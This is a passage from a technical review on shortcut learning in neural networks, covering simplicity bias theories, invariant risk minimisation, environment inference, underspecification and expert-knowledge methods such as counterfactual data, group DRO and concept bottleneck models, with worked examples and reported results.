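*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) questions that assumption. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures, for each pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training, so researchers can use it to predict how training will go.

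The kernel has independent directions, each of which is a pattern of outputs across the examples, such as a high output for every bird over water. For a network trained on squared error, the fraction of the error left in direction i after time t is e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and λᵢ, the eigenvalue, measures how fast the network learns that direction. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times that of the intended feature, 63% of the error in the intended feature's direction remains when only 1% remains in the shortcut's.

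Lim and colleagues worked out which directions a linear network learns quickly when its data fall into clusters. Other things being equal, a cluster's direction has a larger eigenvalue if the cluster contains more examples. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show a bird in its usual habitat, so the background matches the bird in the large clusters.

Speed alone would not explain why the shortcut still dominates after long training, when the slower directions have had time to catch up. For clusters in unrelated directions, Lim and colleagues found that the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

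w = πr / (V + πr²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, r is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average scatter within clusters. If there is no scatter, w = 1/r and the cluster's share makes no difference. But if V and r are both 1, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. Real images are scattered, so a shortcut shared by most of them keeps its influence.

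This also limits what spectral decoupling can do. Earlier work had attributed much of the preference for shortcuts to cross-entropy training, which tends to maximise margins. Lim and colleagues proved that for a linear network, as spectral decoupling's penalty on large outputs grows, the result approaches what training on squared error would produce, which still favours the shortcut.

They checked the account on a pretrained ResNet-18 with Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. The shortcut labels matched the directions the network learns fastest better than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so they were explaining a known preference rather than predicting one.

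### Feature choice as data compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. For N examples,

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × unexplained bits per label.

A rule's complexity counts against it once, while its errors add up with every example. A crude rule can therefore be better than a more complex one for a small dataset but worse for a large one.

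As an invented example, suppose that a shortcut is right 90% of the time. If it assigns 90% probability to its answers, it leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per label unexplained. An intended rule that is right 97% of the time leaves 0.194 bits, but suppose that it takes 5,500 more bits to describe. Leaving out the cost of describing the shortcut, which counts equally towards both totals, the comparison is:

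| Training examples | Shortcut (bits) | Intended rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 469 | 5,694 |
| 20,000 | 9,380 | 9,380 |
| 100,000 | 46,900 | 24,900 |

The intended rule saves 0.275 bits per example, so it needs 5,500 / 0.275 = 20,000 examples to offset its extra 5,500 bits. If the shortcut were right 95% of the time, the intended rule would need about 60,000 examples. If the shortcut were right 97% of the time, the intended rule would save nothing per example, and the shortcut would still take 5,500 fewer bits however much data there was.

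To test this account, Marty and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST with three features: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark in the last column of pixels. They could make the watermark harder to learn by using more patterns. To estimate a rule's complexity, they trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra errors the networks made on new examples before they had fully learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

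They then compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch between features with the size at which trained networks switched. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

The account is good at predicting when a switch will happen, but it takes the ease of learning each feature as given, so it does not explain why a network learns colour more easily than shape.

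### Architecture, training or data?

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the preference to the network's design, particularly its activation function. Its experiments used images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. A network with ReLUs relied on the digits. When only the photograph was informative, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance.

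The team then had a program design new activation functions. The program repeatedly trained networks with a candidate function and adjusted the function to improve their accuracy on separate images in which only one of the two parts was informative. It optimised one function for the photographs and another for the digits. Networks trained from scratch on the original ambiguous images relied more on the photographs with the first function and more on the digits with the second. The training data and the rest of the network were the same, so the activation function caused the difference.

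The designers still had to supply images that showed which part they wanted the network to use. Even with the new curve, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits after enough training, so the training process matters too.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reviews other evidence that SGD is not the whole cause. Networks trained without gradients have generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, and even networks with random weights tend to represent simple functions.

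Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, attribute more of the preference to training. In their model, each example pushes the network towards either the shortcut or the intended feature, and a push has more effect when it matches those from the rest of the batch. They proved that training on all the examples at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the intended feature. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it. The proof assumes that separate parts of the network have already formed for the two features.

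This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network learned the shortcut under SGD. But their proof requires large batches, which vary little from one to the next, so both results could be right.

Lim and colleagues attribute the preference more to the data, since even their linear networks favoured the shortcut when most examples shared it. Hermann and colleagues found linear models almost unbiased, partly because they counted only reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier, whereas Lim and colleagues' linear network is already the best linear fit to its unbalanced data. Its reliance on the shortcut is a fault only if the designers expect the balance to change.

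### More data and larger models

The accounts differ on whether, and how soon, more data would help. For the linear networks of Lim and colleagues, more examples in the same proportions would not change the preference, because the preference follows from those proportions. The compression account predicts that, with enough data, a network will switch to a more predictive rule. In the second experiment of Shah and colleagues, the linear feature left 0.1 bits per label unexplained and the slabs left none, so with enough examples the networks should switch to the slabs. Gradient starvation suggests the switch could come late, because the few examples on which the shortcut fails have to supply most of the error signal.

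More data can also lead a network to rely on a spurious feature. The watermarks in the experiment of Marty and colleagues were spurious but highly predictive, and hard to learn because there were many of them. Networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on the digit's shape, while those trained on more data switched to the watermarks. There can therefore be a middle range of dataset sizes in which a network uses the intended feature, because it has enough data to stop using the simple shortcut but too little to learn a complex one.

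Making a network larger does not reliably fix the problem. Hermann and colleagues found that depth increased the bias, and Teney and colleagues report that width changes which functions a network can represent but not which ones it favours. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used one linear feature and none of the 249 slab features.

Pretraining on other data may help more than size alone. Marty and colleagues argue that a pretrained network already has some of what a complex rule needs, so the rule is easier to learn and the crossover comes earlier. Şirin and colleagues found that some large pretrained models avoided the low-frequency shortcut but others did not. Some of these models were much less accurate than small networks trained from scratch on images with the low frequencies removed.

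## Can data alone show which features are spurious?

Simplicity bias helps explain why networks often use the wrong feature. But no learner, however good, can in general work out which feature is right from ordinary pairs of inputs and labels alone, no matter how many it has. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives an example small enough to check by hand.

### Two stories behind the same data

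A dataset has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and a binary label Y. X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time. Half of the examples come from one data environment and half from another, but nobody recorded each example's environment.

In the first story, X₁ is the intended feature. It causes the label, which matches X₁ 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ is a spurious copy of the label that matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.

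In the second story, X₂ causes the label, and the label matches X₂ 85% of the time in both environments. X₁ is now a spurious copy of the label, matching it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

Within each environment, whether one feature matches the label has no bearing on whether the other does, so the probabilities multiply:

| | Both match | Only X₁ matches | Only X₂ matches | Neither matches |
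|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1, environment 1 | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.6000 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.1500 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.2000 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0500 |
| Story 1, environment 2 | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.6750 | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.0750 | 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.2250 | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0250 |
| **Story 1, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| Story 2, environment 1 | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.6800 | 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.1200 | 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.1700 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.0300 |
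| Story 2, environment 2 | 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.5950 | 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.1050 | 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.2550 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.0450 |
| **Story 2, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

Each pooled row is the average of the two rows above it. Half of the labels are 1 in both stories, so the pooled data are identical, and a learner that receives only these data cannot behave differently in the two stories. If it relies on X₂, it will fail in the first story once the link between X₂ and the label changes, and if it relies on X₁, it will fail in the second. More examples would only give better estimates of the same four numbers.

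The theorem of Lin and colleagues extends this to any dataset pooled from several environments. For every causal story that fits the data, another fits equally well in which at least one of the spurious features has become a cause of the label. The proof rebuilds the data in a different order. In the simplest case, with one intended feature V and one spurious feature S, the rules of probability allow anyone to write

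P(V, S, Y) = P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(V | S, Y).

This also describes a way to generate the data by drawing S, then the label given S, then V given both. The result has exactly the original distribution, but S now causes the label.

A causal explanation can fit the data without being believable. A doctor would reject the explanation that a patient's file number causes her cancer, but she would be relying on medical knowledge rather than anything in the dataset. How well a feature predicts the label doesn't show whether it is spurious either. *FiLoRA* (2026) compares intended and spurious features across several datasets and reports that the spurious ones separated the labels nearly as well, and sometimes better.

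### What labels for data environments add

Anyone who knows which environment each example came from can tell the two stories apart. In the first, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, X₂ is the feature whose match rate stays the same.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method, usually called IRM, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that developers often discard the information this method requires. The makers of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes. This hid which patterns were stable across groups.

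IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

A representation that includes a spurious feature breaks the condition if the best way to use that feature differs between environments. Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

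minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how much the loss in an environment would change if w moved away from 1, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

In the first story, a model that uses only X₂ and learns from the pooled data will be 85% confident in its answers, which is too confident for environment 1, where the best multiplier would be 0.80, and not confident enough for environment 2, where it would be 1.27. A model that uses only X₁ will be 75% confident, which is correct in both environments, so its penalty is zero. But the X₂ model has the lower average loss, so with cross-entropy loss the X₁ model beats it only if λ is above about 19.

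Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test images. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that uses only shape can reach at most 75%.

Someone still has to choose the environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset randomly in half gives environments that do not differ usefully, and that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious links or destroy the stable one.

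### Inferring the environments

Many datasets come without environment labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a way to infer them, called EIIL:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way on the pooled data.
2. Sort the training examples into two groups so that the reference model breaks the invariance condition as badly as possible. If it uses only colour, this puts the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other.
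3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model with IRM or a similar method.

On Colored MNIST, EIIL scored 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the real environment labels. The groups EIIL infers can differ far more than the real environments, since colour may match the label in all of one group and none of the other. On Waterbirds, the photographs of birds over land and water, EIIL raised accuracy on the hardest group from 60.3% to 78.7%, while a method that used the true groups reached 84.6%.

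EIIL does not contradict the theorem, because it adds the assumption that ordinary training will learn the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs either advance knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference model that picks it out. When they reduced the share of deliberately wrong labels in Colored MNIST from 25% to below 10%, shape predicted the labels better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape instead. EIIL then failed, while ordinary training did well.

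Lin and colleagues made the same point by building MCOLOR, a twin of Colored MNIST that follows the second story, in which colour determines the label and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. They also tested learning from failure, which trains two models together. The first is meant to pick up biases, and the second gives more weight to the examples the first gets wrong.

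| Method | Uses environment labels? | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape in both datasets, and the other two methods without environment labels relied mostly on colour. Only IRM relied on a different feature in each dataset. Spectral decoupling also did well on Colored MNIST without environment labels, but tuning on the test conditions had supplied the missing information.

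Other methods replace the missing labels with different assumptions. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) propose GALA, which works on graphs such as the structures of molecules. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an extra variable recorded with each example, such as a time or place.

| Method | How it separates the features | What has to be true |
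|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Sorts examples using a reference model | The reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature |
| Learning from failure | Gives more weight to a first model's mistakes | The first model relies mainly on the spurious feature |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation | Clusters the examples, then looks for features that are stable across clusters | Spurious features differ more between clusters than intended ones do |
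| GALA | Compares the examples that an assistant model gets right and wrong | The assistant model relies on the spurious part of the input |
| ZIN | Sorts examples by the extra variable | Given the intended features, the variable adds nothing about the label, and every spurious link changes with it |

Chen and colleagues say that their assumptions resolve the example of the two stories. The assumptions require every spurious link to vary between environments and rule out cases in which the intended and spurious features are equally strong, but both stories meet these conditions. X₂ is the stronger feature in all four environments, although it is spurious in the first story and intended in the second. The assumptions therefore don't show which story is true unless someone also knows that the assistant model has learned the spurious feature.

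ZIN needs a different kind of knowledge, about how the extra variable relates to the label. Lin and colleagues trained it on satellite data from other continents and tested how well it identified types of land cover in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as the extra variable and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first of ZIN's two conditions. EIIL scored 64.8%, nearly as high as ZIN with location, so its assumption may have held here.

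Automatic sorting also works best when the spurious feature is obvious. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines SpRAy, a tool that groups examples by which parts of the input influenced a model. Its labels were most accurate when the spurious feature was background brightness and considerably less accurate on other datasets. The tool is more likely to pick up features that arose by chance when the groups differ greatly in size.

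### When the environments are too alike

Environment labels help only if the spurious link changes from one environment to another. If all the training photographs of cows show them on grass, grass predicts cows equally well in every environment, and IRM cannot identify it as spurious. In *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) try to filter out such features by penalising variation among examples of the same class. This works if the intended features vary less within a class than the spurious ones, which is again an assumption about the subject matter.

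In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in a simple linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only spurious features can achieve a lower training loss than the right one. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature, so it is an easy case by this standard. For non-linear models, they constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves like the right one on the training data. When the test data differ enough from the training data, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model.

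IRM and similar methods did not consistently beat ordinary training on image tasks in a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which Creager and colleagues cite.

How much the environments differ can matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this diversity by a number γ, which is roughly how far the average values of the spurious features move between environments when the intended features stay the same. They analyse a linear model in which the label influences the spurious features more strongly in some environments than in others. The number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

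k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of intended ones and m is the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data required. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, because a large shift in one feature does not expose another that stays still.

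In simulations with 20 features, four of them intended, the method found 20% of the intended features when γ was 0.1, the same as picking at random. Raising γ to 0.6 increased this to 100%.

The evidence from images is weaker. When Zhou and colleagues made the environments of Colored MNIST more diverse, IRM's accuracy on the hardest group rose from 61% to 84%. But ordinary training, which ignores the environment labels, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so most of IRM's gain probably did not come from better use of the environments.

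### When no efficient method can find the answer

Even if the environments differ enough to determine which features are spurious, finding those features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which the label Y depends on a combination of a few variables hidden among many. They add one spurious variable, equal to μₑY plus random noise, where the strength μₑ differs between environments. Two environments are enough to make the hidden combination the only one that scores best for predicting Y accurately and consistently.

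A program that tries every candidate can find the combination from a manageable number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that any method whose running time grows only polynomially would also solve an underlying search problem that they assume to be hard.

The result depends heavily on that assumption, which resembles the widely held belief that no efficient program can find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from this belief. Their result also concerns a worst case. The difficulty comes from finding the hidden combination at all, since comparing environments easily reveals the one spurious variable.

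Efficient methods can work when the data have more structure. For example, if the spurious features' correlations with the label clearly change across environments while the intended features' correlations stay the same, a program can test the features one at a time. Zhou and colleagues think that Colored MNIST and Waterbirds roughly have this structure.

In the simulations, trying every set of features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best computationally efficient method. With 20 features there are only 4,845 possible sets of four, so a computer can check them all. For larger problems, the same search would be practical if an expert could rule out most of the features in advance.

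### Underspecification

Sometimes a shortcut improves the test score, so testing favours the wrong model. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a diagnostic network that uses the marks will score better on such images than one that ignores them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. One of these models may use the intended features, but its score doesn't distinguish it from the others. Which model the developers get can then depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

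Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate, D is the average time that a person stays infectious, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease and N is the population. At first S is almost equal to N, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

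In an invented example, an epidemic with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days has the same growth rate, 0.2 per day, as one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with less than 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D, and that equally good fits could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists narrow the range with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

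D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

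The seed also affected how much models relied on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. For each version, the researchers then measured the correlation between how strongly it linked occupations with gender and the share of women in those occupations in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The architecture and data may have created a preference for shortcuts, but they did not determine how much a given model would use this one.

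Ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease likewise varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for a model that classified skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain on only one of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues tested, and they describe that result as exploratory.

They recommend stress tests, which check a model on cases chosen to reveal whether it has learned what its users need. More examples from the same source would not have exposed the difference between the eye-disease models. Someone had to know that clinics use different cameras and that the choice of camera should not change the diagnosis.

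## How is expert knowledge built into data, features and models?

Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model for prioritising the care of pneumonia patients. It had learned to predict that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma, but hospitals had given those patients better care, so they had better outcomes in the data. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites the case as an example of an accurate model that would have been dangerous to use.

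A doctor who sees the asthma rule will reject it, but still has to get that judgement into the model. Von Rueden and colleagues, in a survey of informed machine learning, classify methods partly by where knowledge enters: the training data, the range of models the learner can choose from, the learning algorithm (including its loss function), or a check on the finished model. The theorem about rival causal stories implies that experts must supply something the data alone cannot, wherever their knowledge enters.

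### Editing the data

The most direct way to build expert knowledge into data is to remove the spurious feature from the training examples. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* with 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy. Sonographers freeze an image and then add text and measurement markers called calipers. A network trained to outline organs in these images learned to rely partly on the marks, which are absent during a live scan. The team painted over the marks and trained a second network on the cleaned images.

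They then used 110 recordings in which a sonographer marks a frozen image, and compared each network's outlines from before and after the marks appeared. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is 100% when two outlines coincide. For the head, agreement rose from 89.1% with the first network to 98.4% with the second, and for the cervix it rose from 82.4% to 97.0%. The method works only for marks that someone has noticed and can erase cleanly.

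Experts can also add counterfactual examples, which are copies of real examples altered in one respect. The copy keeps its label if only the spurious feature changes, and gets the opposite label if only the intended feature changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, changed the intended feature. They paid online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. Each review is then paired with a near-copy that has the opposite label, so any word the editor left alone, such as "horror", occurs equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either.

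A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of new original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of original reviews and 92.0% of edited ones correctly. BERT, a larger language model, lost less accuracy on edited reviews when trained only on originals. Workers took about five minutes to edit each review, and the project, which also covered a second task, cost $10,778.

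The editors did not have to name any spurious features, but they did have to change every intended one. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) showed that a model can otherwise learn to ignore the intended features that editors leave unchanged. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If editors always create contradictions by changing the verb ("eating" to "drinking"), the model learns to check verbs. It may then miss a contradiction that comes from changing "two children" to "three children", because the number was as uninformative in training as a spurious feature would be. The paper also proved, for a simple linear model, that adding the edits does more harm than good when the edited features carry too little of the intended signal.

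The same effect appeared in RoBERTa, another pretrained language model. After training on 700 examples and 700 edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new examples of that kind. It scored 55.0% on examples that editors had changed by adding or removing a negation, compared with 69.3% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The editors' habits also strengthened some shortcuts already in the data, such as the link between negation words and contradiction.

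Counterfactual knowledge distillation requires less from the expert in advance. A generative program alters each image just enough to change a biased model's prediction, and the expert then decides whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the model was responding to a spurious feature, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared this method with four other correction methods, mostly on sets of 1,000 images in which each rare group had only eight training examples. Counterfactual knowledge distillation gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. In one test, the model had to judge the brightness of a square but had learned to use the background, and the method raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. However, a network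 trained on unbiased data stood in for the expert, so these results show what the method can do when the expert is reliable and doesn't tire.

### Dividing the data into groups

An expert who can name the spurious feature can use it to divide the examples. In Waterbirds, crossing the type of bird with the background gives four groups. The smallest, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a model can fail on it with little effect on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

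minimise over θ: max_g E_g[L(x, y; θ)],

where θ stands for the model's weights and E_g is the average over group g.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this is not enough by itself. On the celebrity photographs, grouped by hair colour and gender, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with or without it. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, so minimising the maximum group loss has little effect.

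Group DRO worked once training stopped early enough to prevent memorisation. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.3% on the celebrity dataset. On Waterbirds it reached 86.0%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training to convergence. Average accuracy was three to four percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

If the expert picks the wrong feature, the real shortcut may work equally well in every group, so a model can satisfy the objective while still using it. A model can also keep using a second shortcut that nobody named, for the same reason. The method also needs enough examples in each group. With eight training images per rare group, group DRO raised the average accuracy on the brightness task only from 51.1% to 61.3%. Accuracy was higher, at 64.2%, with group labels from an automatic tool than with the true labels. The reproducibility study treats such reversals as a sign of unreliable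 tuning, since the validation set had only two images from each rare group.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that group DRO did no better than ordinary training on four tests of image models. Its worst-group accuracy was 0.2 to 1.1 points lower, mostly within the variation between runs. Group DRO may have little to correct when no single shortcut dominates.

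### Penalising the wrong explanation

Ross and colleagues put the expert's knowledge into the loss function. The expert marks parts of the input as irrelevant, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)².

Here A_nd is 1 if the expert marked input d of example n, such as one pixel of an image, and 0 otherwise. ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The derivative measures how much the predictions would shift if that input changed slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues also included a standard penalty on large weights.

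One experiment tested whether marking a feature as irrelevant stops a network from relying on it. The images were handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training gave 55% accuracy on the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant did as well as one trained on digits without squares, which scored 96%.

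The penalty would steer a network towards a shortcut just as effectively if the expert marked the wrong pixels as irrelevant. In another experiment, tiny coloured images could be classified either by whether the four corners matched or by whether three pixels at the top differed. Networks always learned the corner rule until the team marked the corners as irrelevant, and then they learned the other rule.

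The penalty weight λ is also hard to choose, because a model that uses the shortcut normally scores well on validation data too. Ross and colleagues recommend making the penalty about as large as the prediction loss. If experts cannot say in advance which features are irrelevant, developers can train a series of models, penalising each for sensitivity to the features that earlier models relied on most, and an expert can then choose among them.

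*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reviews a later, interactive approach called explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a model's explanations and the corrections become the mask for further training. Other methods, such as RR-ClArC, deal with shortcuts that have no fixed place in the image. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a direction in the network's internal features that represents the spurious feature. Finding that direction requires examples with and without the feature, and mislabelled examples can make the result inaccurate. On a medical dataset of follicles, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with automatically generated ones.

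All these methods assume that changing a model's explanation changes how it decides. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this assumption with pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds, where the shortcut was a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. They compared explanation penalties with a simpler use of the same expert masks, which was to add training images showing only the garment.

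| Use of the expert's mask | Largest average gain in accuracy when the shortcut no longer helps |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the explanation | 1.6 points |
| Extra training images showing only the garment | 4.8 points |

The penalties made the explanations look much better, shifting up to 14 percentage points more of their weight onto the garment. Dembinsky and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, with agreement between the explanation and the expert's mask as the proxy. The derivative describes only how a model responds to small changes, so a model can satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. Neither approach did much against the tint, because no mask can separate the tint from the garment. A large pretrained image model started out more accurate and had less room to improve, but showed the same pattern.

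### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model must reach its answer through features that experts have named. One part of the network, g, turns the input x into concept scores ĉ = g(x), and another predicts the label from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training minimises

L(ŷ, y) + λ Σᵢ L(ĉᵢ, cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the expert's label for concept i. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this to 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and a doctor could correct a wrong concept score and see the grade change.

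The experts have to list enough concepts to determine the answer and leave out spurious ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that they can reliably exclude a spurious concept only if they know about it in advance. If the list is too short, accuracy falls. Some designs compensate by also giving the predictor other information from the image, but the predictor can then use shortcuts again. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that blocking this extra information can make predictions much worse.

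Even a model without such a route can get round the bottleneck. A concept score is usually a number such as 0.83, and its exact value can carry information about the label that a plain yes or no would not. Researchers call this leakage, in a different sense from the leakage of answers into a dataset. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. If knowing whether a bird really has red wings removed 10% of the uncertainty about its species, and the model's red-wing score removed 15%, the leakage would be 0.05.

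On this measure, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs. The lowest score, 0.002, went to a design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead tests models by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they are unrelated to the picture or the class, and then retraining. If the retrained model still predicts the class, it must be getting its information some other way.

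The concept labels can also cause problems. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that in the standard bird dataset, which has 112 concepts and 200 species, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. A network can therefore learn to report a red wing from anything that identifies the species, even when the wing is not visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports a reference accuracy of only about 37% for predicting these species from concepts alone. Rounding each score to yes or no, as the "hard" bottlenecks described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do, limits the information a score can carry but does not make it depend on the wing.

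Concepts can still be useful when experts judge them after training. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) extracted concepts automatically from a pretrained model, named them, and trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears in its usual habitat. Group DRO cannot help on this version because two of its four groups are empty. Keeping only the concepts that described birds raised accuracy on land birds over water from 71.3% to 86.6% and lowered accuracy on birds in their usual habitats by less than two points.

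### Symmetries, directions and physical laws

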